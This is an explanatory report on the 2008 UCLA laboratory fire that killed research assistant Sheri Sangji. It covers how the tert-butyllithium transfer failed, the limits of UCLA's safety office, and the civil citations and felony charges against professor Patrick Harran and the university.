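# The criminal prosecution of UCLA chemistry professor Patrick Harran after the death of Sheri Sangji

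## What happened in the laboratory on 29 December 2008?

On 29 December 2008, a syringe of a chemical that ignites in air came apart in the hands of Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant in the laboratory of Patrick Harran, a chemistry professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She died of her burns 18 days later. In December 2011, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Harran with felonies, accusing him of willfully violating California's workplace safety standards. They also brought felony charges against the university's governing board. Neither case reached a trial or produced a guilty plea. The board settled in 2012. In 2014, Harran signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which charges stay pending and a court dismisses them if the defendant meets set conditions. A judge dismissed his charges in September 2018. The Los Angeles Times (2018)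 described the prosecution as thought to be the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory.

The most detailed account of the fire is by Baudendistel (2009), in *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report*. Brian Baudendistel worked for California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, in its Bureau of Investigations, which examines workplace deaths for possible crimes. He named Harran and the university as suspects, so his conclusions about fault are allegations. But much of his physical detail matches an earlier reconstruction in *Learning From UCLA*, which the chemistry journalist Kemsley (2009) based on public records.

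### The people and the institutions

Sangji grew up in Karachi and graduated from Pomona College in California with a chemistry degree in May 2008. She planned to become a lawyer. According to Allen (2014) in *A young lab worker, a professor and a deadly accident*, she was working in chemistry while she applied to law schools. After a few months at Norac Pharma, a small drug manufacturer, she joined Harran's group on 13 October 2008. Harran estimated that she spent two-thirds of her time setting up analytical instruments and one-third on chemical synthesis.

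Harran was also new to UCLA, having arrived that July from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, where he had become known for synthesizing a sea-squirt toxin that kills cancer cells. UCLA gave him an endowed chair and $3.2 million to set up his research. In December his group of about seven paid researchers was still in temporary rooms on the fourth floor. The rooms were well under half the size of the laboratories the university was renovating for him one floor up.

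Harran was the group's principal investigator, the scientist (usually a professor) who runs a research laboratory, hires its staff and directs their work. Principal investigators have a great deal of independence, and Harran interviewed and chose his own researchers and set the direction of their projects. He was often away lecturing, and he left much of the day-to-day teaching of technique to senior members of the group. UCLA's laboratory manual gave principal investigators the "primary responsibility" for what their staff did, which included deciding what protective equipment the work needed, writing standard operating procedures (step-by-step methods for hazardous tasks) and checking that people followed them. Allen contrasts this arrangement with industry, where new hires come in through one front door and executives can issue commands to every laboratory. A university's professors are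 scattered across departments, and their students and staff turn over constantly.

The Regents, the 26-member governing board of the University of California, are legally the university itself, so they were Sangji's employer and later the other defendant. UCLA's Office of Environment, Health and Safety had a staff of 55, about 20 of them inspectors, for roughly 2,000 laboratories. One of its inspectors had visited Harran's laboratory two months before the fire and recorded people without lab coats.

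### How the chemical is meant to be moved

Tert-butyllithium is pyrophoric: it ignites on contact with air. It also reacts violently with water, giving off flammable gas. Sangji needed it to turn vinyl bromide into vinyllithium, the first step of a longer synthesis. E. J. Corey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Harvard, told Kemsley that this was an acceptable method. The danger lay in getting the chemical out of the bottle. The manufacturer, Sigma-Aldrich, sold it dissolved in pentane, an extremely flammable solvent, in 100 ml glass bottles with a seal that a needle can pierce. The chemist has to transfer the liquid to the reaction flask without exposing it to air or moisture.

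Sigma-Aldrich published a method for doing this in a technical bulletin, AL-134. With a syringe it goes roughly as follows:

1. Dry the glassware in an oven. Flush the bottle and the reaction flask with dry nitrogen and keep them under slight pressure, so that no air can get in.
2. Clamp the bottle in place inside the fume hood, the ventilated cabinet in which chemists handle hazardous substances.
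3. Push a needle one to two feet long through the seal and down into the liquid. A needle of that length spares the chemist from tipping the bottle.
4. Let the nitrogen pressure drive liquid into the syringe and push the plunger back. Do not pull the plunger. Take slightly too much, then force the excess and any bubbles back into the bottle.
5. Carry the syringe quickly to the flask and inject the liquid through its rubber seal. Use a fresh syringe for the next transfer.

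The company recommended transferring volumes over 50 ml through a cannula, a tube with a needle at each end. Nitrogen pushes the liquid through it from one sealed vessel to another, so nobody has to hold a container of it. Mark Potyen, a Sigma-Aldrich scientist, also told investigators that, as a rule of thumb, a syringe used for pyrophoric liquids should hold at least twice the volume drawn.

### The transfer, step by step

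Sangji's notebook records one earlier run of the reaction, on 17 October, four days after she started work. The quality of her training for it later became a central dispute. The October run used 53.79 ml of tert-butyllithium. In December she wanted three times as much product and needed 159.5 ml, which is more than one bottle holds. She planned to draw it in three lots of about 53 ml with a 60 ml plastic syringe. Harran talked with her on the morning of 29 December and knew she meant to scale up the reaction, though he said he did not know by how much. He later called the scale appropriate.

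The campus was nearly empty for the winter break. Sangji worked unsupervised at a fume hood, where crowding pushed her toward the open front edge. One postdoctoral researcher, Wei Feng Chen, was doing his own work in the same room, and another, Hui Ding, was next door.

Sangji's needle was about two inches long (Baudendistel gives both two and two and a half inches, and Kemsley gives one and a half). Harran told Baudendistel that a needle like that would not reach the surface of the liquid even in a full bottle. She therefore had to tip the bottle or lay it on its side, and she could not do either with the bottle properly clamped. She had to hold the bottle with one hand, which left only the other for the syringe. Potyen said he would only do it with a clamp, because using the syringe takes both hands.

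The syringe was also too small under the doubling rule, which limits a 60 ml syringe to 30 ml. With 53 ml in a 60 ml barrel, the plunger is almost nine-tenths of the way out, where it wobbles and has very little travel left. A raised ring inside the barrel was supposed to stop it, but the syringe maker's American representative said the ring could resist at most 10 pounds. Drawing about 50 ml requires a 100 ml syringe, which comes only in glass.

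The plunger of a plastic syringe also fits too tightly for nitrogen at a safe pressure to move it, so the user has to pull. Pulling can draw a little air in between the plunger and the barrel, where the chemical reacts with moisture and leaves salts that make the plunger stick. The user naturally pulls harder, which is risky when the plunger is close to the end of the barrel. Reusing a syringe makes sticking more likely, and Baudendistel concluded that Sangji appeared to be reusing hers.

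Few of these habits were unusual on their own. Harran told UCLA's fire marshals that he preferred not to pressurize the bottle because the liquid "can jump on you." Sangji's college adviser said chemists commonly used plastic syringes for this reagent. Paul Hurley, the senior researcher whom Sangji had emailed for help before her October run, said he usually did not clamp the bottle and would fill a syringe to its capacity. In about one transfer in 20, he found the plunger hard to move and pulled a little harder. He had pulled the plunger all the way out a few times, though most likely never with a pyrophoric liquid.

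The quantity was larger this time. Hurley estimated that he had made such transfers of more than 10 ml only five to ten times during his doctoral work, and a graduate student in Harran's group said the typical transfer there was under 10 ml. A slip at that scale spills a few drops or a few milliliters. Sangji was holding up to 53 ml in each of three transfers, using a technique that left almost no margin for error. Harran conceded that 50 ml in a 60 ml syringe was "pushing it," said that she should have had a needle of six or eight inches, and told the fire marshals that he would have preferred a cannula.

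### The fire

The plunger came out of the barrel. The liquid spilled over Sangji's hands and torso and immediately caught fire, igniting her synthetic sweatshirt. She was wearing thin nitrile gloves and no lab coat. Accounts differ on whether she had eye protection.

The room had an emergency shower, but Sangji ran the other way, toward the exit. Chen wrapped his own lab coat around her to smother the flames. The coat caught fire too, so he dropped it and poured water on her from a nearby sink until the flames were out. Ding called 911 and ran upstairs for Harran. Campus police logged the call at 2:54 p.m., and the first responders reached the building seven minutes later. Nobody put Sangji under the shower until then. Benderly (2015), in *Death in the Lab*, adds that nobody in the laboratory had ever drilled for a fire.

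A fire-resistant lab coat would very probably have reduced Sangji's injuries, but nobody can say by how much. Baudendistel argued that an ordinary cotton coat would have been "wholly insufficient" and that the work required a fire-resistant one, which Potyen called the bare minimum. Harran maintained that cotton was enough. What happened to Chen's coat is evidence against Harran's view, although wrapping a coat around someone already on fire is a harsher test than a splash on a coat that she is wearing and can pull off. Harran's lawyers later argued that there was no guarantee any lab coat would have prevented the injuries.

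Sangji had second- and third-degree burns over about 43% of her body. She was conscious at first, and her doctors expected her to live. Over the next two weeks the burns deepened and her organs began to fail. Her heart stopped during an operation to remove dead tissue, and her family took her off life support on 16 January 2009. An acceptance letter from the law school at Berkeley, her first choice, arrived on the day of her funeral in Los Angeles.

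### What remains uncertain

Nobody knows exactly why the plunger came out. Sangji told Los Angeles fire investigators at the hospital that she had pulled it too far. Kemsley lists several possible reasons. The plunger may have jammed and then given way, or Sangji may have forgotten to open the nitrogen line to the bottle and been pulling against a partial vacuum. The syringe melted in the fume hood, so investigators could not check it for a blockage.

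Some details suggest that she had already completed her first draw, which would make a jam more plausible. The county's hazardous materials team recorded neutralizing a solution containing dilute tert-butyllithium, so some of the chemical had probably already reached the flask. Harran also found a bottle on its side with about 20% of its contents left, whereas one draw from a full bottle would have left nearly half. The amount left is weak evidence, since the bottle had been lying in a fire.

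Accounts also differ on whether hexane, a flammable solvent, was involved. Sangji told the fire investigators that it had spilled on her clothes and ignited, and Kemsley's reconstruction accordingly includes her knocking over an open flask of it. Baudendistel noted that hexane had no part in the reaction and that there was no open container of it in or around the hood. According to Allen, Sangji said pentane. Whoever took down her hospital statement may have misheard her, since they wrote the main chemical's name as "Perbutyllithium" and pentane was the solvent in the bottle she was drawing from. The missing flask does not prove much, because Harran had neutralized the reaction at the emergency crews' request and cleaned up the glassware before a UCLA deputy fire marshal photographed the hood. Whether hexane spilled affects how fast the fire grew and how much fuel it had, but not how it began.

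### Timeline of the legal case

- **May 2009:** Cal/OSHA fines the university $31,875 for safety violations.
- **23 December 2009:** Baudendistel completes his report, which goes to the district attorney with a recommended charge of involuntary manslaughter.
- **December 2011:** The district attorney charges Harran and the Regents with felony violations of the state labor code, but not with manslaughter.
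- **July 2012:** Prosecutors drop the case against the Regents in return for safety measures and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name.
- **5 September 2012:** A judge enters not-guilty pleas on Harran's behalf.
- **August 2013:** A judge finds enough evidence to send Harran to trial, by Allen's account; Benderly dates the trial order to November 2012.
- **June 2014:** Harran and the district attorney enter a five-year deferred prosecution agreement.
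- **6 September 2018:** A judge dismisses the charges nine months early, over prosecutors' objections, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*.

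## What power did UCLA's safety office have over professors before the fire?

UCLA's Office of Environment, Health and Safety (the safety office) had noticed the missing lab coats in Harran's laboratory, yet some of his researchers kept working without them. Whether such a finding changes anything depends on what the office can do, or credibly threaten to do, to make a reluctant professor comply.

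The best evidence of the office's power over professors comes from interviews that Baudendistel recorded in the second half of 2009. He questioned the office's director, James Gibson; William Peck, who managed laboratory safety from 2002 until he retired in July 2009; and Michael Wheatley, the chemical safety officer who had inspected Harran's rooms. Gibson and Peck spoke under oath. A lawyer for the university attended each interview, and all three men had reason to play down what they had known before the death. Baudendistel published summaries with selected excerpts, not full transcripts. Still, the three men gave much the same account of how inspections worked. They disagreed mainly about whether the office could enforce anything.

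### Responsibility on paper

UCLA Policy 811, in effect since July 1998, divided responsibility for safety by rank. The chancellor was responsible for the policy across the campus. Vice chancellors had to implement and enforce it in their areas, deans and department heads had to run safety programs and budget for them, and principal investigators were responsible for compliance in the work they controlled. The safety office was responsible for "monitoring compliance". The policy also gave it "designated inspection and enforcement activity from the appropriate Vice Chancellor or safety committee". The wording is awkward, but it seems to mean that the office had only the enforcement power that a vice chancellor or committee delegated to it.

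The laboratory safety manual gave the office even less power, making it responsible for "assisting" departments and professors. It was to help them identify hazards, give technical guidance, run training and develop safer ways of working. Principal investigators had a written duty to implement new practices that the office recommended, but none of the passages Baudendistel quotes sets a penalty for ignoring a recommendation. And because the principal investigator chose the protective equipment, an inspector who wanted to see lab coats was questioning the professor's decision.

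### How much the office could see

The safety office had about 20 inspectors for roughly 2,000 laboratories, or about 100 each. The real load was probably heavier, because Gibson said only five inspectors worked under Peck on laboratory safety. Peck said he had a staff of about 15 but did not say how many of them inspected. Chemistry had its own safety officer, Wheatley, because injuries were most likely there. He had to inspect about 250 laboratories a year, roughly one every working day, and also handled training and hazardous waste. He had joined UCLA in May 2008 and began inspecting in October, so Harran's laboratory was one of his first. His earlier inspections, at a medical center, had concentrated on biological hazards.

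Even the figure of 2,000 was a guess. In October 2009 Gibson said that his office was still trying to find out how many laboratories there were. Gibson, Schröder and Wayne later admitted in *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (2014) that at the time of the fire it was unclear how many laboratories, principal investigators or researchers the campus had. By 2012 the office had listed 3,621 laboratory rooms and was still finding more. Gibson and his co-authors had helped to run the reforms they described, which gave them some reason to make the earlier period look bad, but these admissions also reflect badly on Gibson's own office.

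They also write that researchers often did not know the safety policies, that the office's staff had "little or no understanding" of the experiments they were inspecting, and that the two groups mistrusted each other. In the month after the fire, a team checked more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops in the chemistry department. In eleven laboratories, it found cabinets for chemicals that react with water directly underneath the emergency showers. Nobody had noticed or corrected this for over a decade, although the office was supposed to inspect every laboratory once a year.

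The office had no say when a new professor set up a laboratory. Peck said the office did not usually know in advance that a new professor was coming, but Gibson thought the chemistry department generally told the chemical safety officer. The department gave the professor the keys, and nobody from the office inspected the rooms before work began. Kemsley reported that UCLA added new laboratories to the annual inspection cycle and did not necessarily give them extra help during setup.

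Nobody checked whether incoming professors knew the safety rules, and principal investigators did not have to take safety training. Harran said that nobody at UCLA had explicitly discussed his responsibilities for training and safety with him. He had signed a form, in a batch of appointment papers, stating that he had received and read a safety handbook, but he did not recall seeing the handbook. Professors usually got the laboratory safety manual at their first annual inspection. When Wheatley came to inspect Harran's laboratory, about three months after the group began work, he had no copy to give them because he was updating the addresses and contact details. Wheatley said that he gave Harran a copy later, but he could not remember when and kept no record. Harran could not say whether he had received it before the fire.

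The office offered new graduate students a two-hour session on general laboratory safety, but they could start work without it. The session ran once a quarter, so Sangji, who started in mid-October, had missed it and would have been expected to attend in January. Harran believed his assistant had been told it was not open to her category of employee. In an e-mail quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*, he complained about the "pitiful state of the safety office" and said it had offered Sangji no training. His complaint about general training was fair. But the manual made him responsible for training in the particular hazards of his research, and Wheatley said professors were also responsible for sending new staff to the general session.

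UCLA's scientists accepted closer control in some fields. Anyone working with radioactive materials needed radiation training. After the fire, a faculty-led committee recommended bringing oversight of chemical and physical hazards closer to that of radiation and biological safety.

### The inspection cycle

Wheatley generally notified the professor about a week before an inspection so that someone from the laboratory could accompany him. He then walked through with a checklist covering chemical storage, waste, fume hoods, fire safety, paperwork and protective equipment. He noted whether the people he happened to see were wearing protective equipment, but he did not check whether the laboratory had enough coats for everyone.

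The checklist also left out most of what people did at the bench. Professors did not have to tell Wheatley what experiments they were running. Before the fire, he had never reviewed a laboratory's standard operating procedures, and no policy required him to. Peck said inspectors might check whether a laboratory had any, but would not know when one was needed. An inspector following the checklist could therefore have noticed the missing lab coats in Harran's laboratory, but probably not the short needles or the overfilled syringes.

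After the visit, the inspector sent the professor a written report, usually with a copy to the department chair. By custom, the professor then had 30 days to correct the hazards listed in it, though no university policy set a deadline. The 30 days generally applied whether the problem was missing paperwork or people handling dangerous chemicals without protection. Baudendistel asked Wheatley whether he saw a problem with letting a violation continue that long, and Wheatley said no, as long as the laboratory corrected it within the 30 days.

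Inspectors largely decided for themselves whether to go back and check that a problem had been corrected. An inspector who returned and found it uncorrected wrote another report. Peck called this "the only mechanism", though he added that the staff could take a serious problem to the director. He remembered discussing uncorrected problems with Gibson's predecessor, James Greenwood, but there was no record of those conversations and he could not recall what came of them. Gibson said he could not recall a principal investigator who had refused to correct a problem, but this is weak evidence that professors complied. A professor could agree to make a correction and then do nothing, and the office might not have found out because follow-up was left to each inspector.

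### One finding, from inspection to fire

On 30 October 2008, Wheatley walked through Harran's temporary laboratories with Andrew Roberts, a graduate student in the group. Roberts remembered having several weeks' notice of the visit, but neither he nor the two other people Wheatley saw was wearing a lab coat. Wheatley told Roberts to let the others know they needed coats, but did not think he had spoken to them himself. He also thought they had not been doing laboratory work at the time, though he had not paid much attention. He described both of them as blond, so Sangji was probably not one of them, although her time card shows she was at work that day.

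Wheatley's report stated that lab coats and gloves "must be worn while conducting research and handling hazardous materials". But Roberts testified under oath that Wheatley had told him wearing a coat was up to the researcher. Harran gave the same account, but he had heard it from Roberts. Wheatley could not remember whether he had said it. He agreed that no university policy required lab coats at the time and that the manual's guidance on protective equipment was "all recommendation". Peck first called the guidance a requirement, then corrected himself. State regulations, however, did require clothing suited to the work.

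Wheatley sent the report to Harran on 5 November, with copies to Peck, Roberts and the department chair, Albert Courey, and asked to meet within a few days to go over it. In the e-mails that followed (Wheatley and Harran, 2008), Harran asked on 12 November, "Is it possible to wait until we get settled on the 5th floor?" He explained that the fourth-floor laboratories were overcrowded and disorganized, and that he expected to move soon. Wheatley answered the next day that this "should be no problem" and asked Harran to keep him posted about the move, but neither of them proposed a date for the meeting.

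Harran had asked only to postpone a meeting, and neither man mentioned lab coats or a deadline for corrections in his e-mail about the delay. But Wheatley later confirmed to Baudendistel that he had agreed to give Harran more time to comply with the report. Harran seems to have understood the agreement the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that he had made as many of the corrections as he could, given the coming move, and that a reinspection was due afterward.

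Some press accounts leave out that Wheatley, the inspector, had agreed in writing to wait. The Los Angeles Times' *Felony charges filed against UC and a UCLA chemistry professor* gives Harran's explanation about the move but does not mention this agreement. It also states that the required corrections were not made before the fire. This is true of the lab coats, but on its own it suggests that Harran had simply ignored the office. The Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012) includes both the request and the agreement.

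The laboratory did correct some problems. Wheatley wrote that his escort had fixed some during the visit, and Roberts said that he and Paul Hurley, the group's senior researcher, dealt with most of the items in the report. UCLA's chancellor, Gene Block, later told Sangji's sister that the university believed many corrections had been made before the fire but not properly documented. But solvent storage was still a problem. According to Kemsley, photographs taken after the fire showed about 14 gallons of flammable liquid inside one hood.

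Overcrowding was a reasonable excuse for the solvents, since the temporary rooms lacked storage space, but not for the lab coats, which the department's stockroom supplied. Wheatley could have given Harran more time for the solvents and insisted on the coats at once, but nothing in the e-mails or his interview suggests that he considered it. Harran said that he had doubted the finding and suspected that Wheatley had seen people in the student offices, but he did not ask Wheatley about it. Roberts testified that he went without a coat "pretty much every day", and that Harran saw this and said nothing. Harran maintained that he always reminded people to wear their coats.

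Counting from the report, the customary 30 days would have ended on 5 December, 24 days before the fire. The group did not move upstairs until early January. Refusing the extension might have changed little because, as Allen noted, there was no penalty for missing the deadline. At most, Wheatley would probably have come back in December, seen people without coats again and written a second report. But a second visit might have persuaded Harran to insist on coats, since the first report had left him unsure whom it was about.

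### Earlier warnings

The office had known about the lab coats for years. In about 2000, Peck reviewed its inspection reports and found that the most common violations were missing laboratory manuals, badly stored acids and bases, and a lack of protective equipment and documentation. He published the results in a newsletter for the chemistry department. Around 2004 he repeated the review and found "the same problems four years later". He did not write a report this time, but gave the findings to his inspectors so that they would check those points. He did not increase the number of inspections. When asked how the office had paid more attention to the problems, he said that inspectors "just made note of them".

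Wheatley was in a laboratory at least once a day. When he noticed people without coats, he estimated that they made up about a fifth of those in the room. Peck said it was "common knowledge" that laboratory staff did not use the proper equipment. Gibson, who had become director in September 2007, said he had not been aware of the issue before Sangji's accident. Peck believed he had raised it with Gibson but could not recall a specific conversation. Peck had reviewed all of Wheatley's reports because Wheatley was new, but Gibson said he had not seen the one on Harran's laboratory. If Gibson remembered correctly, the person best placed to take the matter to a vice chancellor did not know about it.

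Two fires or explosions had already injured researchers who were not wearing lab coats. On 13 November 2007, Matthew Graf, a graduate student, was sterilizing a glass rod by dipping it in ethanol and passing it through a flame. He knocked over the ethanol, which splashed onto his shirt and caught fire. He burned his hands and torso, needed surgery on his hands, and spent about a week in the burn center where Sangji later died. Peck said the office did nothing extra in response, and that Graf's professor had more or less dismissed the accident as minor. Gibson learned of it only after Sangji's fire.

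UCLA also failed to report Graf's injury to Cal/OSHA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*, the agency discovered the injury in September 2009 while examining the university's records, and later fined UCLA $23,900. Neal Langerman, a safety consultant, told the newspaper that one could speculate that a report would have led to better training and supervision and that Sangji might have lived, though nobody can know. A report would at least have brought in a regulator that could fine the university, which the safety office could not do. When Baudendistel interviewed Graf in September 2009, nearly nine months after Sangji's fire, he found Graf at his laboratory bench without a lab coat.

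The second accident happened on 22 December 2008, a week before Sangji's, on the floor below. Jonah Chung, another graduate student, was finishing a reaction when the vessel exploded, throwing glass, hot oil and chemicals at his face and chest. He had burns and deep cuts, and had been wearing ordinary prescription glasses but no gloves or lab coat. The Los Angeles Times, which did not name him, quoted his statement that he had received safety training at his previous university but none at UCLA since transferring in 2007. Wheatley, who investigated, said that it was normal to discuss an accident with the principal investigator, but that the office did nothing to professors who failed to enforce the use of protective equipment. The office had little time to act between Chung's accident and the fire, especially with the holidays in between, but it had had more than a year after Graf's accident.

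### Which powers were real?

Baudendistel asked Peck whether the office had any authority to enforce the correction of problems it found. Peck said no, and agreed that an inspection report was basically a set of recommendations. A month later, Gibson said that inspectors did have the authority to shut down a laboratory, but would have to see "something serious". He could not recall a case where they had done so.

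The two answers are compatible if Gibson meant an emergency power and Peck meant ordinary violations. Peck had worked in the office for about 15 years and Gibson for two, so Peck is the better witness to what inspectors did. He could be wrong about what the rules allowed, since Policy 811 mentions enforcement. But Peck was the manager of laboratory safety, and he could hardly threaten professors with a power he did not think he had.

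| Lever | On paper | In practice before the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection report | Professors had to implement new practices that the office recommended | Routine; the usual response to inaction was a second report |
| Deadline for corrections | None in university policy | 30 days by custom, which an inspector could extend by e-mail |
| Department chair | Responsible for the department's safety program | Usually received a copy; none of the three men described a chair stepping in |
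| Vice chancellor | Responsible for enforcement, which could be delegated to the office | None of the three described asking for it |
| Closing a laboratory | Available, according to Gibson; Peck said that the office had no enforcement authority | No closure that Gibson could recall |
| Conditions on new professors | No required training or check of competence | None |

After a second report, the office's only remaining step was to close the laboratory. Closure would have been far out of proportion to missing lab coats, especially against a newly recruited professor with an endowed chair, so few professors would have believed the threat. Smaller sanctions might have been more credible. At Texas Tech University, where an explosion badly injured a graduate student in 2010, federal investigators found that some professors saw reports to their department chair as "building a case" against them,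 according to the Center for Public Integrity. Those professors clearly noticed when their chair heard about violations. UCLA's chairs already received the reports, but this put little pressure on anyone because no further step was attached.

Most of these gaps could have been fixed without new laws or much money. On 8 February, six weeks after the fire, UCLA's *Additions to the Safety Procedures in the Department of Chemistry and Biochemistry* (2009) described new procedures to make faculty respond to violations on time and called their compliance "outstanding". The department was assessing itself very soon after a death, but its account suggests that the university could have asked more of faculty before the fire.

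Before the fire, the office relied on persuasion. Peck said it was hard to convince professors that their staff needed protective equipment, and that "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did". Harran described his own position similarly. Asked whether lab coats had been required or recommended in his Texas laboratory, he said a requirement would imply some way of rigorously enforcing it, which had never been his experience. He would "bother people about it", but some made their own decisions when he was away. Unlike the safety office, Harran ran the laboratory, and he visited it several times a day when he was on campus.

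## How did a safety violation become a felony charge?

UCLA's safety office had no practical way to penalize a professor, but the state did. Cal/OSHA investigated the fire twice. A safety engineer's civil inquiry ended in May 2009 with a fine for the university. Its Bureau of Investigations then ran a criminal inquiry, which led to felony charges against the Regents and Harran. The two inquiries covered largely the same failures, but the criminal case also required proof of what Harran knew, and it relied on a law that applied to supervisors as well as employers.

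### The civil citations

Peck reported the fire to Cal/OSHA the same day. Ramon Porras, a safety engineer at the agency, took over the inquiry on 16 January 2009, the day Sangji died. Six days later he interviewed Harran, Chen and Ding with a university lawyer present. He also inspected the laboratory and reviewed documents, including Wheatley's inspection report. As Baudendistel records, the agency cited UCLA under four state safety standards:

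| Standard | Alleged failure | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 3203(b)(2) | No records of safety training for employees in Sangji's laboratory | Regulatory |
| 3203(a)(6) | Unsafe conditions not corrected in time, including the missing lab coats that Wheatley found in October | Serious |
| 5191(f)(4) | No proper training for employees working with hazardous chemicals | Serious |
| 3383(b) | No lab coat or other suitable clothing for work with a pyrophoric chemical | Serious, accident-related |

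Under Justia's *2007 California Labor Code Chapter 4. Penalties* (2007), a violation is "serious" if an accident would probably cause death or serious injury, unless the employer shows that it did not know of the violation and could not have known with reasonable diligence. Cal/OSHA therefore did not have to prove that anyone at UCLA knew about the problems.

Cal/OSHA set the fine at $31,875. The maximum was $82,000, made up of $25,000 for each of the three serious violations and $7,000 for the missing records. Cal/OSHA could have fined up to $70,000 for each violation it classed as willful, but it classed none that way. State law let the University of California apply for a refund, with interest, if it corrected the hazards and the campus avoided another serious citation for two years. These civil penalties applied only to employers, so Cal/OSHA could not have fined Harran himself.

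UCLA at first said it would not appeal, according to *UCLA incurs lab-safety fines* (Schonhaut, 2009). It then appealed, citing undocumented corrections before the fire, the same ground Block gave Sangji's sister. On 26 June it announced that it was dropping the appeal. Three days later, Cal/OSHA announced a criminal investigation.

Kevin Reed, UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs, said the two events were unrelated and that the appeal had distracted the university from improving safety. The criminal inquiry had begun by 16 June, when Baudendistel interviewed Sangji's college adviser and subpoenaed her former employer, but this does not show that UCLA knew about it when it dropped the appeal.

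### The criminal investigation

Reed also described the criminal investigation as normal after a workplace death. Len Welsh, the head of Cal/OSHA, disagreed. He explained in *UCLA may face prosecution* (Schonhaut, 2009) that the agency had to make a preliminary evaluation after a serious accident, but went on to a full criminal investigation less than half the time, and only when it had reason to believe charges might result. Different people carried out the two inquiries, and neither the fine nor UCLA's later safety improvements would affect the criminal one.

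Baudendistel had more evidence than Porras, including subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony. Between June and December 2009, he questioned the safety office's staff, four of Harran's current or former researchers, outside chemists, and finally Harran. His report recommended charging Harran and UCLA with involuntary manslaughter (an unintended killing through criminal negligence) and with willfully violating safety standards, causing a death. It listed the same four standards as the civil citations.

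When prosecutors eventually filed charges, university officials objected that the charges contradicted the civil investigation, Claims Journal reported. They had a point, since Cal/OSHA had already seen the inspection report and had not alleged willfulness. But Cal/OSHA had not found that the violations were accidental either. It issued the citations before Roberts, Peck, Hurley and Harran testified, and their testimony contained most of the evidence about what Harran and the university knew.

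### The law in 2008

The felony charges rested on section 6425(a) of the California Labor Code, which applied to "any employer and any employee having direction, management, control, or custody" of a workplace or of another employee. Such a person committed a crime if he or she "willfully violates any occupational safety or health standard" and the violation "caused death to any employee". The section also covered violations that caused permanent or prolonged injury, so prosecutors might have been able to use it even if Sangji had survived.

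A judge could sentence an individual to up to a year in county jail and a $100,000 fine, or to 16 months, two years or three years in state prison and a $250,000 fine. Because the offense could lead to state prison, prosecutors could charge it as a felony. A corporation faced a fine of up to $1.5 million.

These penalties were fairly new. According to LegIntent's *Labor Code Section 6425*, the maximum in 1991 was six months' imprisonment and a $70,000 fine. The legislature last amended the section in 2011, but the definition of the offense in Counsel Stack's *California § 6425* (2026) still matches the 2007 text. LegalFix's *Section 6425* (2019) also still includes the state prison term.

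California's constitution gives the Regents broad powers to run the university, but Baudendistel cited court decisions holding that those powers do not exempt them from general workplace safety laws.

Federal law has a similar but much weaker offense, 29 U.S.C. § 666(e). In an e-mail discussion among laboratory safety professionals, preserved in *Judge denies three Harran defense motions* (Tung, 2013), the consultant Dave Einolf listed what the government must prove: the defendant is an employer in a business affecting commerce, the employer violated a safety standard, the violation was willful, and it caused an employee's death. Russell Vernon, who directed the safety office at the University of California's Riverside campus, asked whether this made the employer criminally responsible and not the supervisor, and on its face it does. The federal workplace safety act also excludes state governments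 from its definition of an employer, so it would not have covered a public university such as UCLA.

| Provision | Who can be liable | What must be shown | Maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 6428 (civil) | Employer | A serious violation | $25,000 per violation |
| California 6429 (civil) | Employer | A willful or repeated violation | $70,000 per violation |
| California 6423 (misdemeanor) | Employer or supervisor | A knowing or negligent serious violation | Six months in jail and $5,000 |
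| California 6425(a) (misdemeanor or felony) | Employer or supervising employee | A willful violation that causes death or lasting injury | Three years in prison and $250,000; $1.5 million for a corporation |
| Federal 666(e) (misdemeanor) | Employer | A willful violation that causes death | Six months in prison, plus a fine |

Both the California felony and the federal offense require the victim to be an employee. Sangji qualified because UCLA employed her as a staff research associate. Chen told Baudendistel that an undergraduate also had a fume hood in the room where Sangji worked. If an unpaid student had died there because of the same failures, neither law would have applied. Prosecutors could still have considered manslaughter, which does not require the victim to be an employee.

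Graduate students could be classified as either students or employees. Roberts, for example, worked in the laboratory on a university stipend and was classified as a student until mid-2009, when UCLA appointed him a student researcher.

### Control, standards and willfulness

Harran's control over Sangji was the easiest element to prove. He had hired her, and he told Porras that he was her direct supervisor for the reaction. Baudendistel wrote that Harran had assigned her the October run. Harran denied under oath that he had asked her to carry out the procedure, and said he had told her to consult others in the group if she needed to make more starting material. But section 6425 required only control over the employee or the workplace, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he had ordered the particular task.

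The complaint prosecutors filed in December 2011 used three of the four standards from the civil citations, leaving out the one on missing training records. Daily Bruin's *UCLA professor and UC regents charged in staff member's death* (2011) lists the alleged failures: not providing proper chemical safety training, not providing procedures to correct unsafe conditions in time, and not requiring appropriate clothing.

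The standard on clothing required it to be "appropriate for the work being done" and did not mention lab coats. Prosecutors could therefore argue that state law required a coat even though UCLA's policy did not, but Harran could dispute what was appropriate. The standard on correcting hazards was addressed to "every employer", and the question of whether a professor could violate it himself later came up in court.

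The hardest element to prove was willfulness. Section 6425 used the definition in the state's Penal Code, "a purpose or willingness to commit the act", which required no intent to break the law or injure anyone. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that Harran knew the regulations. But the alleged acts were mostly failures to do something, and a supervisor's willingness to let people work unprotected is difficult to prove without showing that he knew they were doing so. Much of the case therefore depended on what Harran knew about how people worked in his lab.

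### Sangji's training

In February 2009, Harran told UCLA's fire marshals that he believed Sangji had used this type of reagent as an undergraduate, and that she had carried out the procedure successfully, "I think three times previously". Schonhaut reported that after the fine in May, Harran publicly called her an experienced chemist who "had performed this experiment before in my lab". He added that he seemed to have underestimated her understanding of the care that such materials needed.

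Baudendistel counted 16 reactions in Sangji's notebook, but the October run was the only earlier one that made vinyllithium. Her college adviser, Daniel O'Leary, said her research at Pomona had not involved pyrophoric chemicals, and neither had her work at Norac. At Norac she first watched her supervisor do an experiment and then repeated it with the supervisor present. The company never let her work in the laboratory without more experienced chemists there.

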